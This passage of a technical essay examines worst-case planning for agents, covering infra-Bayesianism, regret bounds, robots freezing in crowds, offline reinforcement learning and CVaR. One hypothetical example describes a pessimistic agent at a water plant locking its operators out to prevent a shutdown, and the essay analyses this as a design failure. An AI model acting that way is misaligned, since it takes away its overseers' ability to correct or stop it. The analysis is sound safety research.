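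At the start, an opponent that removes blue marbles has to add yellow ones, which also win. But once the agent knows the marble isn't yellow, it no longer counts those wins, so the opponent can lower the agent's chance of winning by replacing blue marbles with yellow ones.

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition that prevents this. The set of probabilities must be rectangular, which here means that it contains every combination of a possible probability for the news and a possible set of probabilities after the news. Much the same property lets a robust planner work backwards one step at a time.

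To make the urn's set rectangular, the agent has to combine any probability of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with any later probability of red from 1/3 to 1. The plan to bet on blue then guarantees 0, because the set now includes the case where yellow has probability 0 and red later has probability 1. The plan to bet on red still guarantees 1/3, so the agent chooses it and keeps to it.

To gain this consistency, the agent gives up the one fact it was sure of, that exactly a third of the marbles are red. In the enlarged set, the probability of red at the start can be anything from 1/9 to 1. The agent also no longer prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", which was one of the choices that made the urn an argument for maximin.

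### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind their incomplete models, in 2020. It keeps the agent's plans consistent without enlarging the set. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and an imagined opponent called Murphy picks the one that is worst for the agent's policy. A prior gives each hypothesis Hᵢ a weight wᵢ. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

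Σ wᵢ · min over e in Hᵢ of E[U | π, e],

where U is its total reward. If every hypothesis contains a single environment, this is ordinary Bayesian planning. With only one hypothesis, it is maximin over one uncertainty set.

To update, the agent keeps two things for each environment in a hypothesis. One is the original probability of each history that is still possible, which it doesn't scale back up to add to 1. The other is a number b, the expected reward from the histories that the evidence has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

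(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the expected reward under m outside L),

where m contains the probabilities and L is what the agent has observed. A final rescaling ensures that a certain reward of 0 is still worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is still worth 1.

In the urn, let x be the probability of blue. After the agent hears that the marble isn't yellow, red still has weight 1/3 and blue still has weight x. The term b is the expected reward from yellow, which is 2/3 − x. A bet on blue is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3, whatever x is. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent bets on blue as planned.

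Someone asked why an agent that knows the marble isn't yellow should care what a bet would have paid if it were. Kosoy answered that people could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties later beliefs to earlier ones, and that learning guarantees concern how well an agent does from its starting point. This gives designers a good reason to build an agent that still considers the yellow payoff. It is less clear that the agent itself has a reason to consider it when it bets.

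### The sudden stroke

Another critic objected that, in the worst case, a person might die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses policies by how well they do in that case. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't consider the worst case overall, because it has a prior over hypotheses. The agent can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

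The river example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the robot puts 95% weight on its usual ranges and 5% on the hypothesis that anything may happen to it if it leaves the bank.

| Action | Usual ranges | Anything may happen | With weights of 95% and 5% | With no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 5 | 0 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Bridge | 5.7 | 0 | **5.42** | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The robot takes the bridge if it uses the weights, but waits if it lets Murphy choose between the two hypotheses. If the robot is doomed under some hypothesis whatever it does, that hypothesis doesn't affect its choice, because it lowers the value of every action equally.

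This is a good answer to the objection, but the weights are themselves single probabilities, and the argument for maximin started from doubts about using those. The designer has to decide which uncertainties get weights and which are left to Murphy, and the axioms above don't determine that choice.

### Worlds that no hypothesis fully describes

Michael Cohen noticed that infra-Bayesianism resembled his pessimistic agent, which asks a mentor for help. Kosoy replied that the two address different problems. Cohen's agent uses pessimism to avoid traps, while infra-Bayesianism deals with worlds missing from the agent's list of possible worlds but does little about traps. Cohen accepted that the proofs concern different things but pointed out that the agents choose actions in similar ways.

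An example from predicting sequences of 0s and 1s shows what infra-Bayesianism adds. Suppose a sequence has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. Every fourth bit is therefore 0. An ordinary learner may have a low error rate on every sequence that a machine with finitely many internal states can produce, and still guess every bit of this one wrong. No such machine produces this sequence for long, so these mistakes barely affect the learner's error rate on the sequences that the machines can produce.

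An infra-Bayesian learner can include the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0 and Murphy picks the rest. A learner that knows every fourth bit is 0 can get a quarter of the bits right even if Murphy foresees every guess. A learner with low regret on this hypothesis must therefore get at least about a quarter of the bits right in the long run on every sequence that fits it, including the square-free one. If the learner did worse on one of these sequences, Murphy could choose that sequence.

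The guarantee covers the learner's score, not what it understands. A learner that always guesses 1 gets about 61% of the bits right but is wrong on every fourth one. A researcher who worked on the theory found this only moderately satisfying. Kosoy thinks the agent's overall success is what counts.

### What the learning results guarantee

The guarantees proved since 2024 limit the agent's regret over T rounds, measured as before against the highest floor that the true hypothesis allows.

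Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that, for a large class of problems with linear structure, regret over T rounds need grow only in proportion to √T. Each hypothesis limits the average outcome with equations. The bound depends on the solutions extending inside the set of possible outcomes rather than only touching its edge, where a small error in the equations could cause a large error in the worst case.

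Appel and Kosoy improved the bound and extended the theory to tasks with several steps per round. For S states, A actions and H steps, their bound on regret over T rounds grows roughly as H√(S³AT). If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, an agent with 20 states, three actions and ten steps would need about 2.4 million rounds to bring its average shortfall below 1. Under an earlier bound, this would have taken 60 million.

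They also point out that the agent can take advantage of a friendly environment. Several hypotheses may be true at once, some more specific than others, and the agent's average reward eventually approaches or exceeds the highest floor that any of them guarantees. This supports Kosoy's reply about the stroke, since an agent that starts with vague, pessimistic assumptions can learn to rely on regularities it discovers. But it has to act to discover them, and the theory still assumes that no mistake is permanent.

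Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a linear special case. In its simpler version, the agent repeats the same action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set of outcomes it considers possible, it enlarges the set. It needs only about log n enlargements, each of which may waste a whole block, and it loses about √n in each remaining block. Over T rounds, the total loss, or regret, is lowest when n is about T^(2/3), and it then also grows roughly as T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T by ending a block as soon as the outcomes depart far enough from the set. No algorithm can improve on √T except by constants or logarithmic factors.

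The special case requires the actions and outcomes each to fill a ball. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex, the set of all probability vectors over a finite list of results, finding the best action becomes NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. This is a serious limit because probability vectors are a natural way to describe outcomes.

Some classes of hypotheses can't be learned. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once. It succeeds if at least one answer is right and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Depending on the class, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds either stays constant or grows as √N or N, up to logarithmic factors. If it grows as N, the learner may keep making mistakes forever.

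### A test with trapped arms

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a two-armed slot machine. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed that Murphy chose whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky. At each step, all the agents in the table picked the arm that looked best.

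| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here measures how much worse an agent does than one that knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times.

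The researchers also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills an opaque box with 10 if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing 1. The theory can represent such a predictor because Murphy responds to the agent's whole policy. The agent chose optimally, taking only the opaque box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. It knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

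### Whether human values fit

People are often cautious in a different way from a maximin agent. Suppose someone can bet any amount at even odds on an event. If the probability lies between 0.45 and 0.7, a maximin agent whose utility is proportional to money bets nothing, because at 0.45 it would lose 10% of its stake on average. If the range is 0.51 to 0.7, it bets everything it has. Many people would bet a little in both cases. More general infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which attach a number like b to each distribution, can produce moderate bets. One critic replied that such a hypothesis seems chosen to fit the behaviour, rather than to describe the facts as it should.

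The mismatch matters if an AI is supposed to learn what people value. Suppose people value a delivery by the ford at 10 and one by the bridge at 6, and would choose to wade. A maximin robot with those values takes the bridge. To make it wade, a designer would have to raise the ford's value above 11.4, and the robot's values would no longer match what people say they want. The values that make a worst-case planner behave well may therefore look strange to the people who check them.

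Kosoy's later theory of agents that are part of the physical world, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has the more troubling consequence that an agent can want a computation to run but can never want one not to run. The agent's values concern which computations the universe runs, and a mind counts as a computation. The agent can find evidence that a computation is running, but it can't rule out that the same computation is also running somewhere out of sight. Because it plans for the worst case, it assumes that any computation it dislikes is already running there, so stopping a nearby copy doesn't improve the worst case. Most people want some experiences, such as agony, not to happen, and it isn't clear how they could express that wish to such an agent.

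## How worst-case planning becomes too cautious

Several of the worst-case planners described so far were more cautious than they needed to be. Sometimes the cause is a poorly chosen uncertainty set. A rectangular opponent can combine river levels that never occur together, and an opponent inside a neural world model can choose latent states that no real image would produce. A designer can fix these faults by choosing a better set. But a worst-case planner can also go wrong when its set is accurate. It may rate all its options equally, stop moving, or keep avoiding something it has never tried. It may also do something drastic rather than cautious.

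### When every option has the same worst case

The maximin rule helps only if some options have better worst cases than others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example from Heger that meets this condition. Leaving out a small term common to all the figures, one policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310. Choosing the second policy lowers the average by 1 and raises the worst result by 266, which most people would consider a very good trade.

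The minimax rule stops being useful when the same disaster is possible whatever the agent does. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge three rows wide, with a cliff beyond the first row. Whichever way it tries to move, it has a 1% chance of slipping one row towards the cliff instead. The robot receives a reward of −100 if it falls, which ends the walk, and 10 if it reaches the far end.

Under outcome-level maximin, the robot assumes that it will slip at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its position has a value of −100 in the first row, −90 in the second and −81 in the third, whichever move it chooses. In the first row, stepping off the cliff and stepping back from it both have a value of −100, because the robot might slip as it steps back, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer either move. The reward at the far end doesn't affect these values, even though a robot in the third row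 would have to slip three times in a row to fall, which has a probability of one in a million.

In 2003 Gaskett tested Heger's Q̂-learning, which applies outcome-level maximin, on a cliff task with random events. According to García and Fernández, the agent was so pessimistic that the method could do more harm than good, and it never reached the goal. Gaskett also tried a compromise, β-pessimistic Q-learning, which moves the value of each action towards

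r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum and minimum are over the agent's next actions a′. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and raising it makes the agent more pessimistic. At β = 0.5 the agent was about as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, although it did sometimes reach the goal.

The formula may explain why a setting halfway along the scale was still so pessimistic. The minimum is over the agent's own actions, so the agent plans as if it might make the worst possible move next. Suppose it could step onto a square beside the cliff where the best next move is worth 10 and the worst, walking off the edge, is worth −100. With β = 0.5, the square is worth −45, so the agent would avoid it even if there were no risk of being pushed off the cliff.

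Ties can also occur when the opponent chooses probabilities from a range. Suppose a dam upstream of the robot at the river might burst and destroy it wherever it is, and the robot places no limit on how likely that is. The ford, the bridge and waiting then all have a worst-case value of 0. If the robot can establish that the probability of a burst is at most 1%, the values become 4.95, 5.64 and 0.99, and it takes the bridge as before. The robot can make this choice without knowing the exact probability, as long as it has an upper limit.

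When an agent's options are tied, it may pick the most reckless of them. Harsanyi's traveller could be killed by a car in New York as easily as by a plane crash on the way to Chicago, so outcome-level maximin doesn't clearly recommend staying at home. A second rule for breaking ties, such as the one Abate and colleagues propose, helps only when the worst cases are exactly equal. If one option's worst case is even slightly better, the agent still picks that option, which is often to stand still.

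### Robots that freeze in crowds

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, found that once a crowd is complex enough, existing planners classify every way forward as unsafe, so a robot trying to cross the crowd stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. They called this the freezing robot problem.

Trautman and Krause concluded that the planners froze because they treated people's movements as independent of the robot's, when in reality people make way for it, and that the predictions and their uncertainty had little to do with the problem. Other researchers had tried to predict people's movements more precisely, because predictions become less certain the further ahead a planner looks, until the places where people might be cover the whole room.

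Suppose five people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 5 metres wide. The gaps between them are half a metre wide, and the robot is 0.6 metres wide. A planner that predicts their paths perfectly, but assumes that they will ignore the robot, still finds no way through. If two neighbours each move 10 centimetres aside, the gap between them grows to 0.7 metres and the robot fits.

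The planners in this research usually reject paths with too high a chance of collision, rather than following the maximin rule. A maximin planner has the same problem, and it is harder to fix. Adding a model in which people make way doesn't change the plan, because the planner still prepares for the worst model in its uncertainty set, in which they don't. The designer has to remove the uncooperative models from the set or limit their probability, and needs evidence about people's behaviour to justify either change.

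Trautman, Ma and colleagues later collected such evidence in a university cafeteria for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot tried to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. Diners barely noticed the robot at first, so the researchers gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

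They compared three planners that could move in any direction. The first predicted where each person was heading but assumed that nobody would react to the robot. The other two accounted for people's cooperation with the robot, but only one of them also used the first planner's predictions.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 126 | 63% | 63% |
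| Cooperation, simpler predictions | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperation, detailed predictions | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The first two columns come from Trautman and colleagues, who conclude that cooperation made the robot more than three times as safe. However, the cooperative planners did more of their runs in thin crowds, where every planner did better. The last column adjusts for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each crowd density to the mix of densities that the first planner faced. After this adjustment, the best planner is about twice as safe as the first. The planner with simpler predictions still does better than the one that predicts individuals well but ignores cooperation, which supports the 2010 finding. No planner was reliable above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder.

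The planner without cooperation was often dangerous, not just slow. It couldn't find a safe path through the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid getting too close to people.

Another planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that looked safe, predicting half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop. It never had an unsafe run, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre, or about 11 people in the 20-square-metre test area, it froze completely and waited for people to leave. The researchers had deliberately made this planner simple, and one that could also steer might have kept going in denser crowds. At most densities, the best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as a human driving the robot by remote control.

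### Options the agent never tries

An agent that keeps moving can still be too cautious about what it tries. If the robot takes the bridge because it has no data on the ford, it will keep gathering data on the bridge and never learn about the ford. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem only because it has a mentor.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-armed slot machine. The first arm has a 50% chance of paying 1. The agent's data contain only pulls of this arm, so it has no information about how often the second arm pays. The agent then plays 100 rounds.

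A maximin agent always pulls the first arm, which guarantees an average total of 50. An alternative is to pull the second arm ten times, keep pulling it if it has paid at least six times, and otherwise return to the first. This plan gives the following average totals:

| Chance that the second arm pays | Always the first arm | Ten trial pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
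| Any chance equally likely | 50 | 60 |

The trial can lower the average total by at most 5 and can raise it by as much as 50. The maximin agent still refuses the trial, because its worst-case total would be 45 with the trial and 50 without it. Learning can't raise the worst-case total, because the opponent can always make the second arm worthless.

Ni and colleagues compared two kinds of agent on this machine. They trained a collection of models on the data, and the estimates for the second arm varied about ten times as much between models as those for the first. The conservative agent subtracted a penalty from each reward in proportion to this variation, which is a softened form of worst-case planning. With a large enough penalty, it pulled the first arm every time, however good the second one was. The other agent maximised its average reward over all the models, with no penalty. It learned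 to try the second arm briefly and then settle on whichever arm was better. It lost a little reward this way when the second arm was worse, and gained much more when the second arm was better.

They also prove that data and models exist for which averaging does better than worst-case planning by a definite margin, with positive probability, though they don't show that such cases are common. The proof uses the concentrability coefficient, which measures gaps in the data. For a worst-case planner, a single model with an infinite coefficient makes the whole coefficient infinite, even if that model is very improbable, whereas an improbable model has only a small effect in an average over models.

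The trial pulls are attractive partly because a bad pull does no lasting damage. Suppose the first pull of the second arm might break the machine and leave the agent with nothing. If every payout chance is equally likely, an agent that maximises its average reward would still try the arm if that risk was below about 17%. That may be acceptable for a slot machine, but few people would accept it for a robot that can only find out whether wading is fatal by doing it. Ni and colleagues suggest putting penalties back where safety is critical.

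### Averaging over models on 33 datasets

To test the idea on harder problems, Ni and colleagues built an agent, NEUBAY, and trained it on 33 standard datasets of simulated robots. NEUBAY learns 100 world models from each dataset and trains its policy in simulated runs that each use a single model. The policy remembers the whole run, so it can learn to infer from early results which kind of world it is in and adapt.

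When a simulation stops, the agent has to estimate the value of everything that would have come next, and these estimates tend to be much too high for unfamiliar actions. A penalty hides this error, so an agent without one needs another way to reduce it. NEUBAY simulates for longer, because the discount factor then gives the final estimate less weight. With γ = 0.99, for example, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY stops a simulation only when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter limit that ended simulations much earlier, the average score on one group of walking and running tasks fell from 80 to 23.

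NEUBAY achieved the highest average score yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues call it competitive with the leading conservative methods, which is fair for the first group of walking and running tasks, where it averaged 80.1 and the best conservative method averaged 83.6. On a second group of walking and running tasks, it scored 64.7 against 73.3. On tasks where a robot arm handles objects, it scored 21.1 against 28.1 for the best rival that also learned a world model. It did far worse when a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, scoring 28.8 against 64.9.

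The results depended strongly on the data:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random actions | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

Conservative methods therefore still did better when the data showed fairly good behaviour but little else. This makes sense, because an agent that stays close to decent behaviour loses little performance, and its models were trained on few alternatives. If the recorded behaviour is poor, an agent that stays close to it loses much more.

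Finished systems differ in many ways besides caution, so Ni and colleagues isolated its effect by adding penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY and keeping the rest of the design the same. On the first group of walking and running tasks, a small penalty left the average score at about 80, and the largest reduced it to 57. Heavy penalties significantly worsened the results on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. But on one medium-quality dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. In the maze tasks where NEUBAY had some success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43 to 5, so lack of caution can't explain why it lost to the conservative methods there.

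These results suggest that designers should adjust the amount of pessimism to the data, but the experiment doesn't show how to choose that amount in advance. The best penalty differed between datasets. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing the agents in the real environment (here, the simulator that had produced the data). This is common practice, but someone with only a fixed record of experience can't do it.

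### When doing nothing has the worst floor

In the river examples, waiting was safe because it earned 1 for certain. If doing nothing is risky, the same rule can lead to drastic action.

Suppose an agent manages an old dam above a village. The outcome is worth 100 if the dam holds and 0 if it bursts. The agent's best guess for the risk of a burst is 1%, but it can't rule out 30%. Reinforcing the dam would subtract 3 from the outcome's value, but would lower the best guess to 0.5% and the highest plausible risk to 20%. The agent could also demolish the dam in a controlled way, which would ruin the farmland below but spare the village. That outcome is worth 80 for certain.

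| Action | Value at the best guess | Worst case over the ranges | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dam alone | **99** | 70 | 0 |
| Reinforce it | 96.5 | 77.6 | 0 |
| Demolish it | 80 | **80** | **80** |

A maximin planner blows up the dam that a best-guess planner would leave alone. Giving the opponent more power makes drastic action more attractive, so under outcome-level maximin the agent would demolish the dam even if the risk of a burst were one in a billion. The same rule made the robot stay on the riverbank. In both cases the agent picks the option with the least uncertain result, whether that means acting or not.

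Better evidence can lead the agent to choose a less drastic action. If engineers showed that the risk after reinforcement was at most 15%, the agent would reinforce the dam instead, because doing so would guarantee 82.45.

If a maximin agent destroys a resource, it does so out of ordinary risk aversion. An agent that manages a fuel depot, for instance, might burn off the fuel under control. Talk of an opponent can make this look like an attempt to keep the fuel from an enemy, but the opponent is only a way of calculating. Destroying the fuel raises the agent's floor only if some model in the uncertainty set describes a way for the fuel to do harm, such as an accidental fire. People clear dry brush before the fire season for the same reason.

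This reply is right about the motive, but the agent may still give up far too much for safety. Suppose the fuel is worth 5 and the depot 100, and a fire would destroy both. The best guess for the risk of fire is 0.1%, but the agent can't rule out 10%. If it keeps the fuel, the worst-case expected value is 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, so it gets rid of the fuel and keeps the depot, worth 100. It has given up 5 to avoid an expected loss of about 0.1, which is nearly 50 times smaller.

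The problem is more serious when the agent is uncertain about people. Suppose an agent runs a water plant and scores 100 if the plant keeps running and 0 if the operators shut it down. It could lock the operators out, which would prevent a shutdown but lower its score by 2. A best-guess planner that estimates a 1% chance of a shutdown expects to score 99 if it leaves the operators in control and 98 if it locks them out, so it leaves them in control. A maximin planner that can't rule out a 10% chance of a shutdown expects only 90 in the worst case if it leaves them in control, so it locks them out.

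The main fault here is the score, which counts every shutdown as a loss even when the operators have a good reason for it. A best-guess planner with the same score would also lock them out if it thought a shutdown likely enough. But worst-case planning makes the agent act on the highest probability of interference it can't rule out, which gives it a stronger motive to take control. Cohen and Hutter's agent has some protection against this, because at a high enough level of pessimism it would probably never be the first to lock anyone out. An agent that models locking people out as routine and harmless doesn't have this protection.

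### Is too much caution a graceful failure?

Cohen defended pessimism on the grounds that an agent that does too little fails gracefully. The cafeteria experiment offers some support for this. The planner that froze in dense crowds had no unsafe runs, and it started moving again when people left. Human drivers had no unsafe runs in 85 attempts, so a robot that stopped and handed control to a human driver would have lost little more than time. An agent's owners can also see that it has stopped, while an overconfident agent may fail without warning.

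But the same experiment shows that an agent that can't find a safe plan doesn't always do less. When the planner without cooperation found no safe path, it hugged the walls, which made it more dangerous. Even stopping affected other people. Trautman and colleagues note that when a robot stops completely, nobody can tell whether it is broken or waiting for them to move. The cooperative robot turned on the spot to look for a way through, which showed people that it was trying to pass.

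Stopping suddenly is dangerous for some machines. García and Fernández discuss learning to control a model helicopter, which can't recover on its own after a crash. If its controller stopped acting in mid-air, the helicopter would crash, which is what caution is supposed to prevent. Similarly, a car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane endangers the cars behind it. In such cases the designer needs a safe fallback, such as landing or pulling over, and the agent has to choose it while it is still possible.

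Delay can also do harm even if stopping is easy. Suppose the robot at the river is carrying medicine that a patient needs to survive. Delivering it by the bridge is worth 6, and the patient's death is worth −100. If the bridge collapses, the patient dies and the robot, worth 1, is also lost, for a total of −101. With a risk of collapse between 0 and 5%, crossing has a worst-case value of 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 101 = 0.65, so a maximin planner that uses this range crosses. An outcome-level maximin planner compares −101 with −100 and waits, which makes the patient's death certain in order to avoid a risk of at most 5% of also losing the robot.

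The planner that uses the range crosses only because the designer counted the patient's death against waiting. If waiting still earned 1 and a failed crossing −101, the robot would stay on the bank. A designer can prevent some harmful delays by including the harm of inaction in the score. But once inaction is penalized, a worst-case planner can no longer rely on stopping to avoid a bad score, and it may blow up the dam instead. Excess caution is most likely to do little harm when stopping is safe and someone else can take over, and the designer has to arrange both before the agent needs them.

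## Rules between the worst case and the average

A designer who finds the maximin rule too cautious can use a less cautious rule instead of returning to the best guess. Under several such rules, the worst case influences the plan without fully determining it. These rules preserve different parts of maximin's worst-case guarantee, and they don't all lead the robot to take the same route across the river.

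In the one-crossing river example, the ford earns 10 and has a risk of loss between 0.02 and 0.5 (best guess 0.1). The bridge earns 6 and has a risk between 0 and 0.05 (best guess 0.01). Waiting earns 1. The best-guess planner chooses the ford, and the maximin planner chooses the bridge.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over a set fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 20%. If the robot trusts its best guesses, the worst 20 of 100 ford crossings are 10 losses and 10 successes, which average 5. The worst 20 of 100 bridge crossings are one collapse and 19 successes, which average 5.7.

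These are exactly the maximin values. Averaging over the worst fifth gives those outcomes five times their usual weight and ignores the rest, which is also what an opponent would do if it could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most five. Five times 0.1 is 0.5 and five times 0.01 is 0.05, the upper ends of the robot's two ranges. In general, for a fraction λ,

CVaR(X) = min over P′ of E[X | P′], where P′(ω) ≤ P(ω)/λ for every outcome ω.

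Here X is the reward and P is the nominal model. At λ = 1 the rule is ordinary averaging, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches outcome-level maximin. The robot wades if λ is above about 23.5%, waits if λ is below 1.2%, and takes the bridge for values in between.

CVaR therefore guarantees a minimum expected return in any environment where no outcome is more than 1/λ times as likely as the nominal model predicts. But this limit is the same whether the model is based on ten crossings or ten thousand. Multiplying a probability of zero by 1/λ also still gives zero, so if the model leaves out bridge collapses, the planner will ignore them.

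CVaR penalises bad luck as well as ignorance. If the robot knew that the ford's risk was exactly 0.1, a maximin planner would wade, but a CVaR planner with λ = 20% would still value the ford at 5 and take the bridge. That may suit an owner who can't risk losing the robot, but more data will never make this planner take more risk if its best guess stays the same.

A similar-sounding measure, value at risk, gives much less protection. At the 20% level, it is the highest reward that the robot has at most a 20% chance of falling below. This is 6 for the bridge and 10 for the ford. The ford's losses don't affect its value because they happen only a tenth of the time.

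### CVaR over several steps

For plans with many steps, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the CVaR of the total equals the worst average total that a limited opponent can cause. The opponent may change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the factors by which it multiplies them along any complete path must be at most 1/λ.

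Designers can also apply CVaR separately at each step. In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, Osogami (2012) proved that this is equivalent to robust planning with a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the opponent can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 1/λ at each step. Chow and colleagues consider the step-by-step version very conservative because it allows the worst to happen at every step.

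If the robot wades across ten times and each failure loses only that crossing's parcel, the average total is 90. CVaR at 20% is 75.8 when applied to the whole trip and 50 when applied step by step, because the opponent can then raise the risk of failure to 0.5 on every crossing.

The order can also reverse, with a budget for the whole trip giving the lower value, because the opponent can save some of that budget for later steps. If losing the robot ends the trip, wading twice has a value of 7.5 with a budget for each step but only 5.5 with a budget for the whole trip. The opponent raises the first risk from 0.1 to 0.5, which cuts the chance of surviving from 0.9 to 0.5, a multiplier of about 0.56. If the robot survives, the opponent can then use a multiplier of 9 and raise the second risk to 0.9, because 0.56 × 9 is about 5, the limit for the whole trip.

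Finding the best plan under a whole-path budget is harder than evaluating a given one. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that adds the current risk level to the state and works backwards. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the algorithm can return the wrong value and a suboptimal policy, no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. By then other researchers had adopted the method, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

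A small example shows the mistake. A robot drifts to one of two landing places with equal probability. At the north one it receives a reward of 6. At the south one it can take a certain 4, or a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The goal is to maximize the average reward over the worst half of outcomes. If the robot takes the certain 4, that average is 4. If it gambles, the worst 15% of outcomes yield 0 and the next 35% yield 6, so the average is 4.2. The algorithm returns 5, which no plan achieves, because it lets the robot choose its action after the opponent has set the probability of each landing place, when the robot actually has to commit first.

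Hau and colleagues show that evaluating a fixed policy in this way is still correct. Planning methods that record the reward earned so far instead of the risk level are also correct. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a gap between the value the algorithm assigns to a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. This error is bad for a safety method because the planner can report a floor that is too high even if its model is perfect.

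### Charging the opponent for each change

An agent with exponential utility scores a reward X as −exp(−θX), where a larger θ makes it more cautious. Osogami proved that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps, this agent behaves like a robust planner whose opponent may choose any probabilities but pays a penalty for departing from the nominal model. In the version for rewards that Grand-Clément gives,

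−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)] = min over P′ of {E[X | P′] + KL(P′, P)/θ},

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between distributions used earlier for neural world models.

With θ = 0.5, the opponent raises the ford's risk to 94%. This cuts the average reward to 0.57, and adding the opponent's penalty of 3.92 gives the ford a value of about 4.5. The bridge's value is 5.65, so the robot takes the bridge. It takes the ford if θ is below about 0.36.

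The formula also guarantees that in any environment P′, the plan's expected reward is at least the plan's value minus KL(P′, P)/θ. If the bridge's true risk is 0.05, for example, the deduction is 0.08 and the guaranteed minimum is 5.57, slightly below the true expected reward of 5.7. A small error in the model causes only a small deduction, whereas an ordinary uncertainty set guarantees nothing about environments outside it. The deduction is infinite, however, if something can happen that the model considers impossible.

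The penalty splits into a separate term for each step, so the planner can work backwards without tracking a budget. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, this is the only kind of risk measure that allows step-by-step planning and still depends only on how the total reward is distributed. The average and the worst possible outcome count as its two extremes. Step-by-step CVaR can also depend on when the rewards arrive.

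The drawback is that the rule depends on the units of reward. At θ = 0.1 the robot wades, but it takes the bridge if the designer multiplies every reward by ten without changing θ. A robot using CVaR would make the same choice in either case.

### Hurwicz's weighted rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for situations with too little evidence to assign probabilities. The agent gives weight t to each option's worst case and 1 − t to its best case, then picks the option with the highest weighted score. Over the robot's ranges, the ford is worth between 5 and 9.8, and the bridge between 5.7 and 6. With t = 0.8, the ford scores 5.96 and the bridge 5.76, so the robot chooses the ford. It chooses the bridge only if t is above about 0.84.

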